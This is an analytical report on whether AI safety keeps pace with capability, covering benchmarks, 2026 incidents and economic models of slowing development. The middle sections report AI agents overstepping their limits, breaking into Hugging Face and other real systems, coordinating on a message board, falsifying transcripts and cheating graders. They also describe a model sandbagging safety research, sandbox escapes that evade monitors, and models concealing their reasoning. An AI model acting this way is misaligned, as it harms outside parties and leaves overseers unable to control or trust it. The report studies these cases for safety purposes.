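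Nöther and colleagues made a team of AI agents safer without retraining any models. They added a guardian agent that read the other agents' messages and stopped the work if it detected possible manipulation. The guardian reduced the success rate of attacks by a relative 55% for Llama 70B and 27% for GPT-4.1. It did not significantly change the quality of the teams' plans when no attacker was present. The defence was far from complete, but it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that much of safety lies outside the model.

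Chen and colleagues had less success with written advice. They told agents to pause for confirmation when a request was ambiguous, and warned them about common tricks. The warnings helped some of the stronger models, but weaker ones gained little. Many agents still guessed when they should have asked. In this test, capability seems to help a model use safety instructions, which is a more modest benefit than making it safe without them.

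If capability and safety can change independently, a developer has to choose how much effort to put into each. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) propose in *Towards AI-45° Law* that the two advance at the same rate. On a chart with capability along the bottom and safety up the side, development would follow a 45-degree line. They allow some deviation, but place systems that fall too far below the line in a danger zone, with a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" for unacceptable risk.

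Despite its name, the AI-45° Law is a recommendation, not a measured regularity. Yang and colleagues think safety has fallen far behind capability. The angle depends on the scale of each axis, so it has no meaning until someone decides how many points of safety equal one point of capability. The proposal is more useful as a rule that a developer should not advance until its safety measures are adequate for the next model, which is close to Carlsmith's idea of keeping the frontier inside the safety range.

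The Shanghai AI Laboratory, where Yang and colleagues work, later tried to put the idea into practice. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models available by July 2025 and seven areas of risk. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and some reasoning models crossed the yellow lines for deception or for copying themselves to other machines. Newer models had gradually lower safety scores for cyberattacks, persuasion and fraud by several agents working together.

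Part of that decline may reflect greater skill, since the cyber tests asked models to break into practice servers and write working attacks. As with the questions about biological weapons, a model that learns more gets a worse safety score even if its willingness to misuse the knowledge hasn't changed. The added knowledge does make the model more dangerous if someone can get past its safeguards, but the worse score is little evidence of what the model would do on its own.

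### What can distort the scores

Companies that build the most capable models may also spend the most on safety training. Suppose one company has two models with capability scores of 40 and 50 and safety scores of 35 and 30. A richer company has two with capability scores of 70 and 80 and safety scores of 75 and 70. Within each company, the more capable model is less safe. But across all four models, the rank correlation between capability and safety is +0.6, because the richer company's models score higher on both. Averages within companies, like those of Wang and colleagues, avoid this problem. They still can't isolate the effect of capability, since a company's newer models usually receive newer safety training too.

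A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. One of the six kinds of pressure in PropensityBench was a series of messages suggesting that oversight was weakening and the agent was less and less likely to be caught. Like the other five, it increased the use of forbidden tools. If a model behaves better when it seems to be watched, a recognisable test will make it appear safer than it is. More capable models are probably better at recognising tests, so safety scores could rise with capability even if behaviour in ordinary use did not improve.

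Most benchmarks also count failures without weighting them by severity. Booking theatre tickets on the wrong card in LPS-Bench counts as one failure, as does helping to develop a dangerous virus in a PropensityBench simulation. A lower failure rate can therefore accompany greater total damage, as with the imaginary successor that failed a tenth as often and did ten times the harm.

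## What do failures of capable agents in the real world show?

Benchmarks put models in invented situations, and a model may behave differently when it reaches real computers that belong to someone. The 2026 break-ins are too few and too varied for a correlation like those in the benchmark studies, but two developers and some outside investigators have examined a handful of them closely.

### The attack on Hugging Face

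The largest break-in happened in July, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. In the benchmark it used, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The instructions prohibited any other method. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, without the full safeguards of its public products.

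*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at the safety group Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though the company supplied about $400,000 in computing credits.

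ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July one of them set up a message board inside OpenAI's systems. About 1,200 agents used it over the next five days. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any of their tasks. But they believed that the grader would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw, so they looked for clues about the grading at Hugging Face, the company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents joined the attack on the company. OpenAI's grader never made the check they were worried about, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

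Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one that paused after reasoning that it should not harm real systems. Another agent then wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent resumed. Some agents refused to take part because the attack was unethical.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also took over an application that a customer was running on another cloud service, Modal. Between 13 and 19 July, agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. One of its teams had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the alert that exposed the attack came only on 19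 July, eight days after the agents first ran code at Hugging Face.

The two accounts differ somewhat on motive. OpenAI says a primary driver was the search for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents who attacked Hugging Face mainly wanted to understand the grader, since many were already confident that their tasks had no solution. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. Every case they found was a small experiment, and the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the automated grader, not people.

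Wijk and colleagues had far more material than three people could read, so they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model, and the rest on an unreleased research model. The team found its AI assistants error-prone and too ready to adopt the attackers' point of view, and could not rule out that the assistants had lied. The agreement with OpenAI also left out some of the most important questions, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the attacking agents would have done something worse.

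### Four break-ins by Claude

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had entered outside systems. It later found a fourth, from January. In September Anthropic published an assessment of all four:

- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
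- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name like that of its fictional target. In four separate runs it went after the same company, and the damage included deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into the accounts of unrelated organisations, then stopped when it realised they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

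All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The instructions also did not specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures. Claude had repeatedly written that the internet it saw was simulated, and Anthropic took this largely at face value in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By September, the company had judged the conduct misaligned.

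The main reason was experiments in which researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from different points and altered the evidence. Making it clearer that the internet was real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence one piece at a time, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue (biased reasoning) and pursued its task even when this could do harm (recklessness).

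Opus 4.7 did better in these experiments, attacking much less often when it saw hints that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model decided to stop, but it carried on in most reruns, which makes that decision less reassuring.

Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide evidence. This differs from the OpenAI case, although each Claude worked alone and had no message board to find. The models' accounts of themselves may still have been unreliable, since Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently, initially for eight weeks.

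Misconfiguration can't explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that had deliberately given the model internet access.

### Worse conduct, longer reach or faulty tests?

Some security experts mostly blame the test set-ups. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a blog post for the security company Sophos, calls the Hugging Face attack more of a "containment story" than an attacker story. OpenAI's figures give this view some support. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any of its models, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that running models with the instructions and software of its public ChatGPT product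 could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure in this evaluation more than 100-fold.

But a faulty test doesn't fully explain why hundreds of agents continued after recognising that the attack was out of bounds. OpenAI has evidence that training made the tendency worse. During a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, complex cheating and unauthorised communication became more common, and training rewarded the cheating. In Anthropic's models, biased reasoning did not increase during training and has generally declined across releases since Claude 4, although Mythos 5 is an outlier.

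Another possibility is that AI systems have long tended to cheat but can now affect more of the world when they do. OpenAI recalls a game-playing system from about a decade ago that circled to collect points instead of finishing a boat race. That system was cheating too, but it couldn't affect anything outside the game. Anthropic likewise says that its incidents are more severe than earlier ones but not a new kind of misalignment. Cheating is also widespread. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in an AISI study cheated on hacking tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

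More than one of these explanations could be true, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Attempts per comparable run | Damage per attempt | After engineers fix the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing tendency to misbehave | Rise with each generation | May stay the same | Attempts continue |
| Same tendency, longer reach | Stay level | Rises with capability | Attempts continue, but more of them fail |
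| Faulty tests | Vary with the test more than the model | Depends on what the fault exposes | Attempts become rare |

Testing these predictions requires incident rates, not just counts, because people use agents more every month. If incidents rose from 10 in a million tasks to 50 in ten million, there would be five times as many but the rate would have halved. It also matters which agents the rate is calculated over. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were 58% of those that used the message board, but less than 4% of those launched, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

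Anthropic's figures vary even more, depending on which runs are counted. Its first three incidents involved six runs out of about 141,000 in which Claude might have had internet access, or one in 23,500. The company later searched 481 million transcripts of all kinds and found no further incidents of similar severity. Counting all seven runs against that total gives a rate of one in 69 million, but a first scan flagged possible internet access in only 9.2 million of those transcripts. The most informative rate would count only runs in which the model had a real opportunity to do harm.

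An agent is also more likely to break a rule during a longer task, even if it is no more inclined to misbehave. If it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking a rule in each hour of work, the risk is 0.01% for a one-hour task and about 0.3% for a 30-hour task. The Claude runs in question lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

Developers don't yet publish rates like these. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate what caused the most serious ones, and that METR has documented dozens more cases across all the major AI companies.

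Until then, the best comparison comes from giving different models the same scenario. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This is evidence that newer models aren't steadily becoming more willing to cause harm, at least at Anthropic. But the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so the company is cautious about what they would do on the real internet.

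### Better behaved and riskier

In April Anthropic had rated Claude Mythos Preview as better aligned than earlier models but also riskier, because it was more skilled and autonomous. The later incidents fit that view, but they also give some reason to doubt how well a developer can judge alignment. Anthropic had seen even Mythos Preview behave recklessly, for example by searching for users' credentials. Its tests of Mythos 5 before release then did not reveal misalignment as severe as in the break-in. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained both signs that it was simulated and signs that it was real. It has since added one, but thinks other gaps probably remain. So when a developer calls a new model its best-aligned yet, it means the model did well in the situations the developer thought to test.

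OpenAI now bases some of its precautions on a model's capability, regardless of its record. It requires automated monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. For models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, which may have critical hacking abilities, the rule also covers all other tool use.

### Would a more capable swarm be catastrophic?

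Amodei accepts that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. But he fears that a more capable swarm with similar misalignment could take over the internet using a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

OpenAI's transcripts suggest how agents that wanted a passing grade could come to build a botnet. Some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access, credentials and other things that might be useful to the group, much as instrumental convergence predicts. Control of more computers could be useful in the same way. But the swarm was far from united, and its members blocked each other's work, ignored requests to pause and argued about ethics.

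Amodei also assumes that misalignment stays about the same as capability grows. The rate of harmful actions in Anthropic's simulation fell by a factor of about 2.7, which suggests that misalignment can decrease, but a drop of that size would not be nearly enough to offset the increase in damage that Amodei fears. If an attack that now does, say, $10 million in damage could do $100 billion, the damage would rise 10,000-fold, and even a 100-fold drop in the number of attacks would leave the expected harm 100 times as high. His argument can therefore hold even if misalignment decreases, but only if such an enormous rise in damage is realistic.

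That depends on the forecast of capability, which is the least certain part. The July agents reached some goals together that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, so large numbers can partly make up for limited skill. But the attack faded after many of the runs ended, and Hugging Face then cut off access. A persistent botnet would have to survive the loss of the agents that built it. Ordinary malware can do this, but the July attack doesn't show that agents could build such a botnet across the whole internet.

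Defences could also improve. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, and Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its own incidents. However, another new Anthropic monitor, which checks transcripts afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case. These results concern past models, and monitoring will protect people from a more capable swarm only if it can still detect what the swarm's members are doing.

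### Capable models are becoming harder to oversee

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. A common way to monitor a system is to have a second model check its actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported in December that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

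One of these properties is that models have needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. The Chinese-language article *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) gives some of AISI's figures. Without writing out its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model could solve only those that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use.

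AISI also told models to try to escape from a weakly protected simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. A version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards refused in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped without triggering an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. Since refusing depends on the model's willingness and escaping undetected depends on its skill, further training could make it both refuse more often and become harder to catch.

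*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), by an OpenAI team whose advisers included the company's chief scientist, links part of the change to pretraining. The better a model predicts text during pretraining, the better it reasons without writing its steps down. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models can also give it more control over what it writes. The team considers both abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had presented the lack of such control as reassuring.

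If unwritten reasoning improves with pretraining, this kind of oversight may be weakening faster than before, because OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February. Mills (2026) reports in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI says it did not intend Astra to write out less of its reasoning. Mills suggests that models may be getting both safer and harder to monitor. That would make incident rates harder to interpret, since a fall in detected incidents could mean that models behave better or that monitors miss more.

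Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its answer. This training made reasoning easier to monitor in three test models that earlier training had made harder to read, and it also helped with models whose reasoning had not been degraded. Developers would still have to show that it works on a frontier model that can solve hard problems without writing anything down.

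## How much safety does extra time buy?

Extra time makes AI safer only if people use it to lower the risk from later systems. It also adds risk, because systems that are already dangerous stay in use for longer. Whether a slowdown is worth that added risk depends mainly on how much a given amount of safety research lowers the risk. Nobody has measured this quantity, which is called safety productivity.

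### Risk per month and risk per step

State hazard is the monthly risk from keeping or using a system of a given capability. The longer people run a model that might escape their control, the more chances it has to do so. Step hazard is the risk of advancing to a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how large the advance is, not on how long it takes.

Both kinds add up over time to a cumulative hazard, H, which gives the probability of catastrophe:

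probability = 1 − e^(−H)

A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. Suppose the current model has a state hazard of 0.005 a month and moving to the next model has a step hazard of 0.20.

| When the company advances | State hazard | Step hazard | H | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 6 months | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 21% |
| After 12 months, having learned nothing | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 23% |
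| After 12 months, research having halved the step hazard | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 15% |

Waiting six more months makes things slightly worse if researchers learn nothing, and clearly better if they learn enough to halve the hazard of each step. A full pause works the same way, because it stops new steps while it lasts but leaves the existing model running.

### Gan's model

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan uses both hazards in a model of a frontier company. The model covers the period from the first AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, which takes 18 months at full speed. The company's computing power doubles every six months, and the company normally devotes 50% of it to capability research, 45% to serving customers and 5% to safety research.

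Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that lowers both hazards:

hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of advance) × e^(−S)

Every 0.69 added to S halves the hazard. In the basic version, the knowledge never goes out of date, so a month of research on today's model also protects people from every later model.

Gan sets the model's numbers using an example from the AI Futures Project in which regulation cuts the risk of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40%. Gan assumes that the regulation works like a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual share, and calculates that the research must remove 8.3% of all later hazard each month to reach 40%. Over a year, this multiplies the hazard by about 0.36. A 75% risk is a cumulative hazard of 1.386, so the pause lowers the hazard to 0.493, which is a 39% risk. The risk during the pause adds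 the last percentage point.

The 40% is therefore an input to the model, not a finding. The AI Futures Project offered its figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how hard alignment is. Gan's results show what would follow if those figures were correct.

### When a risk cap and a deadline conflict

Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on monthly risk and a limit on delay. The ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. The delay limit is 12 months for every level of capability, because a rival might overtake the company after that.

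Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it about 5.8 times. Even if the company put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the work would take at least 17 months. The deadline allows 30 months (the usual 18 plus 12). If safety research were less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, the work would take longer than 30 months, and no policy could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

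In Gan's model, a company that raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 100%, a 20-fold increase, learns only 2.7 times as fast. Gan assumes that half of normal learning comes from the company watching its own products, which needs no dedicated computing power, and that the other half grows with the square root of the computing power devoted to it. These assumptions are also guesses. If extra computing power sped up learning more than this, the two promises would be easier to keep.

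The 0.57 is a minimum, because a company that spent everything on safety would never build the final model. Gan therefore also looks for a policy that would work. Under this "learn-then-replay" policy, the company first spends a year using all its computing power for safety research. After that year it has four times as much computing power, so it can repeat its original development schedule with an eighth of the total instead of half. It puts the rest into safety research until the final model arrives. The policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan doesn't know whether any policy can.

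At 0.69, the policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% in the full-speed example. Customers would lose 13% of the value they would otherwise get from AI services over five years. They would get nothing for the first 30 months, and few companies could survive that without help. A regulator that could rule out productivity below the assumed value could choose a milder policy, with 7.5 months of learning first. Customers would then lose 4.1% of five-year services and about half of the services in the first two years.

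Many people think 75% is far too high. Gan mentions surveys in which AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%. His 0.57 and 0.69 stay the same when the full-speed risk is lower, but only because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. If the full-speed risk were 10% and the ceiling didn't change, the final model would need only about 2.1 halvings, or six months of all-out research.

### How a slowdown can add risk

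If safety research achieves nothing, most ways of slowing down make Gan's company more dangerous. Capping capability research so that development takes 30 months instead of 18 raises the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer at every level of capability. A rule that lets researchers use only older models raises it by 16.8 points, because it slows development most near the end, when the models in use are most dangerous.

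A 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything. Waiting adds little risk because the first model is fairly harmless, and computing power keeps growing in the meantime. When the company starts again, it therefore spends less time at each dangerous level.

Critics of pauses fear this rush because people would have less time to notice something going wrong. Gan's result depends on the assumption that a step is equally dangerous at any speed. He acknowledges that if danger rose more than proportionally with speed, catching up after a pause could add risk.

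The model also excludes any danger after the final system arrives, on the theory that an AI still under human control could help align its successors. If the danger continued, safety knowledge gained late would be worth more, because it would protect people for longer.

### An adaptive speed limit

Gan's regulator must choose a policy before learning how productive safety research is. In *Technology Speed Limits*, MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a regulator that can respond to evidence. Their model covers any technology that might turn out good or bad and that nobody can scale back once it has grown.

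People can learn about such a technology by doing, which means scaling it up and seeing what happens, but they may then be stuck with something harmful. They can also learn by waiting, because some side effects take time to appear at any scale, though this delays the benefits. The company knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks, because it gets more of the gains or bears less of the harm than the rest of society.

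Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. The regulator caps the scale the technology may reach and adjusts the cap as new evidence arrives. It sets the cap by working out how fast it would expand if it ran the technology itself. The company may go slower but not faster.

Within the limits of the model, they prove that no other rule gives society a better worst-case result, whatever the company's private information and however strong its appetite for risk. The main difficulty is a company that chooses to go slower than the cap. Roughly, if a company with less to lose than society still wants to hold back, it has probably learned something that should make society want the same. The regulator therefore doesn't need to know what the company knows, and shouldn't push it to speed up.

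Many rules look good in advance but give the regulator a reason to change them later, which companies can exploit. A second theorem shows that the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that gives the best worst-case result without this weakness. The rule must also let the company go right up to the cap without penalty.

These theorems support a particular kind of rule, but they don't determine how fast AI should advance. To set the cap, the regulator needs a starting estimate of how likely the technology is to be harmful. Koh and Sanguanmoo also extend the model so that safety research can turn a harmful technology into a good one over time, assuming that this is no easier at larger scales. The right speed then depends on how quickly research can do this, which nobody knows.

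### A year or two, or many years

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, while Lifland expects to need many years, even if AI speeds up the research.

Gan's assumed productivity shows how far apart they need to be. The table applies this productivity to different amounts of extra safety research, done at the usual 5% share before development continues. The table leaves out the risk added while waiting.

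| Risk with no extra time | Safety productivity | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | As Gan assumes | 39% | 16% | 0.8% |
| 75% | Half as high | 56% | 39% | 10% |
| 10% | As Gan assumes | 3.7% | 1.3% | 0.06% |
| 10% | Half as high | 6.1% | 3.7% | 0.8% |

In the first row, two years would greatly reduce the risk, as Amodei says, but the remaining one-in-six chance of catastrophe is not "very small". Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. But Amodei also thinks that very small risks are achievable. He argues that the danger depends on how carefully companies train their models, look inside them and hold them back, so the chance of disaster is not fixed like a roll of dice. Lifland reads him as implying that a slowdown in one country could be enough. Believing that requires assuming a fairly low starting risk, very productive research,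 or both.

The table also assumes that research reduces risk at a steady rate. Research might instead achieve very little until somebody has a crucial idea, and a two-year slowdown could end before that happens.

Others hope that during the intelligence explosion, AI systems will work out whatever people haven't solved about controlling a superintelligence. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) interviews Christiano, the head of the Alignment Research Center, who led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined its board. Christiano expects better graders and fixes for cheating to help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

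Several weak approaches might add up to a strong one. If three independent methods each had a 40% chance of being enough, the chance that at least one was enough would be 78%. But they might all fail for the same reason, for example because a superintelligence could recognise every test. The plan also requires AI that people can trust and that is good enough at safety research before it becomes too capable to control.

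### Can AI do the safety research?

The most encouraging evidence comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten known problems, such as deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks, in small open models. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, reading the literature, proposing and testing training methods, and sharing the results. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the agents could not use a stronger model's answers as training data.

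The agents reduced all ten problems. Their best methods also worked on a test they had never seen and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, while mostly preserving the models' other abilities. On seven of the problems, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one problem. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

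The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers submitted an idea without being able to test and improve it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. It is fairer to conclude that AI can search through methods far more easily than people can, once someone has decided what to measure.

Another experiment is closer to what developers would need, which is for today's model to align the next one. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve the alignment of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best one raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. But the early version had already had some alignment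 training, and the score covered only the ten known problems. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were also only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while the gap between a superintelligence and its overseer might be much larger.

#### Work with a score and work without one

In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) separates running experiments from the conceptual work of deciding what to aim for and how to measure it. Experiments are the most obvious part to automate. He counts designing a good test, which is often the hardest part of alignment research, as conceptual work.

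This helps to explain two findings that seem to disagree. Chen and colleagues found that agents given a human idea to start from did no better than the others, but *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that people still play a pivotal role in AI-run research, particularly in forming ideas. Chen and colleagues' agents had a fixed score to improve, whereas *Aligning Autoresearch* studied the creation of new benchmarks, where the researcher has to decide what is worth scoring.

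There may be no score yet for the most important dangers, because they appear only in models more capable than any that exist. Chen and colleagues also warn that alignment could improve more slowly than capability. Their agents could try many methods because each took half an hour to train. If a fault appears only after a model has worked on its own for two days, an agent can observe it just once in the time these agents had for their whole search.

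frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, a post on LessWrong, points out that developers already have benchmarks for AI that improves AI, but no large, widely used one for safety research. The post also cites a report by OpenAI that GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperformed on safety research tasks. If models do this often, greater capability won't automatically make safety research more productive, and developers may not notice.

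#### Mistakes that nobody catches

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next is safe. They argue that AI systems doing this research could mislead their developers even if they aren't secretly trying to sabotage it.

Somebody has to combine the evidence into one estimate of how likely the next model is to be dangerous. Suppose each of five tests would miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. All five would miss it about 0.03% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 20% of the time if they share the same blind spot. Even if the 20% figure for each test is correct, wrongly assuming independence would understate the chance that all five miss a dangerous model by a factor of more than 600.

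Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written research to make this worse. Many copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Some mistakes might be ones a person wouldn't make, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the test to the model being tested.

People make mistakes too, but in science further experiments usually correct them. Capability researchers find out quickly whether a new model scores better. But if developers wrongly conclude that a very capable model is safe, they may find out only after releasing it. This argument is about future systems and isn't based on measurements, and it leaves room for AI to do much of the work. In Chen and colleagues' study, a monitor caught cheating in 2.4% of the attempts, mostly by agents that retested the same method in the hope of a lucky score.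 Such cheating is easy to recognise, but Bowkis and colleagues worry about errors that neither people nor monitors know to look for.

These findings suggest that AI could greatly speed up safety work on known problems while the rest still goes at human speed. If half the work became ten times as fast and the other half didn't change, the whole would be only about 1.8 times as fast.

### Is it better to slow down early or late?

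The AI Futures Project would rather gain extra time late in AI development, when smarter AI can help. Amodei likewise finds stronger models more useful to study. But these models may be harder to study if they can hide or leave out their reasoning.

Gan compares early and late slowdowns by moving a 12-month pause to different dates. During the pause, the computing power for capability research goes to safety research instead. Safety research done later may be more productive, and less of it may go out of date before the final model arrives. The risk without a pause is 75% in every row.

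| Productivity by the end of the period | Early knowledge still useful by the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting noticeably lowers the risk only if both advantages are present, and then by just three percentage points. It matters much more whether early knowledge lasts, since losing half of it roughly doubles the remaining risk. The methods Chen and colleagues found also worked on larger models, which is mildly encouraging. But those models were at most 4.7 times as large and had the same kinds of fault, so the result is little evidence of how the methods would work on a model that fails in new ways.

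A tripling of productivity may also be too low an estimate if AI takes over most of the research. The case for a late slowdown would be stronger if productivity rose tenfold or more near the end, but nobody has yet compared how much the same amount of safety research reduces risk when it is done with weaker models and with stronger ones.

A late pause is also easier to get wrong. In Gan's example, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three of the 18 months. If productivity is constant, then from about month 16 an extra month of research at the usual share adds more risk than it removes, because the model in use is already too dangerous. A regulator that waited for the most helpful AI would have to recognise the right moment to pause within a few months, while progress was at its fastest.

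## What is lost by waiting?

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and disease. Roughly 62 million people would die during a one-year delay, and a superintelligence could have saved most of them if it could cure both. Delay also postpones other benefits and leaves people exposed for longer to dangers that better technology might remove, such as engineered pandemics.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

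*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares AI development to heart surgery, whereas people who want to halt it often compare it to Russian roulette. The heart patient may die on the operating table, but the disease will kill them without the operation. They can wait for a better surgeon, but they may die before one is available.

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. His first model offers two choices, to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, people live another 40 years on average. With it, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

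(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%

At a risk of 96%, for example, everyone would very probably die at once, but the average would still be 56 years.

The 97% limit depends heavily on how many years superintelligence would add and how much people value them. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. The limit also falls if people care less about the distant future. If each year counts 3% less than the year before, a discount rate Bostrom uses in later models, the 40 years count as about 18 and the 1,400 as about 33, so the highest acceptable risk is about 44%.

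### How long to wait

A more realistic model lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before a launch, m1 the rate after a successful one, P the current chance that a launch would kill everyone, and r the rate at which research shrinks P. Waiting another year has one cost and two benefits, which we can measure as shares of the 1,400 years at stake:

- Some people die before a launch that would have saved them, which costs m0 × (1 − P).
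- The launch becomes safer, which gains r × P.
- People live an ordinary year in the meantime, which is worth one year in 1,400, or m1.

The best time to launch is when the cost equals the benefits:

m0 × (1 − P) = r × P + m1, so P = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

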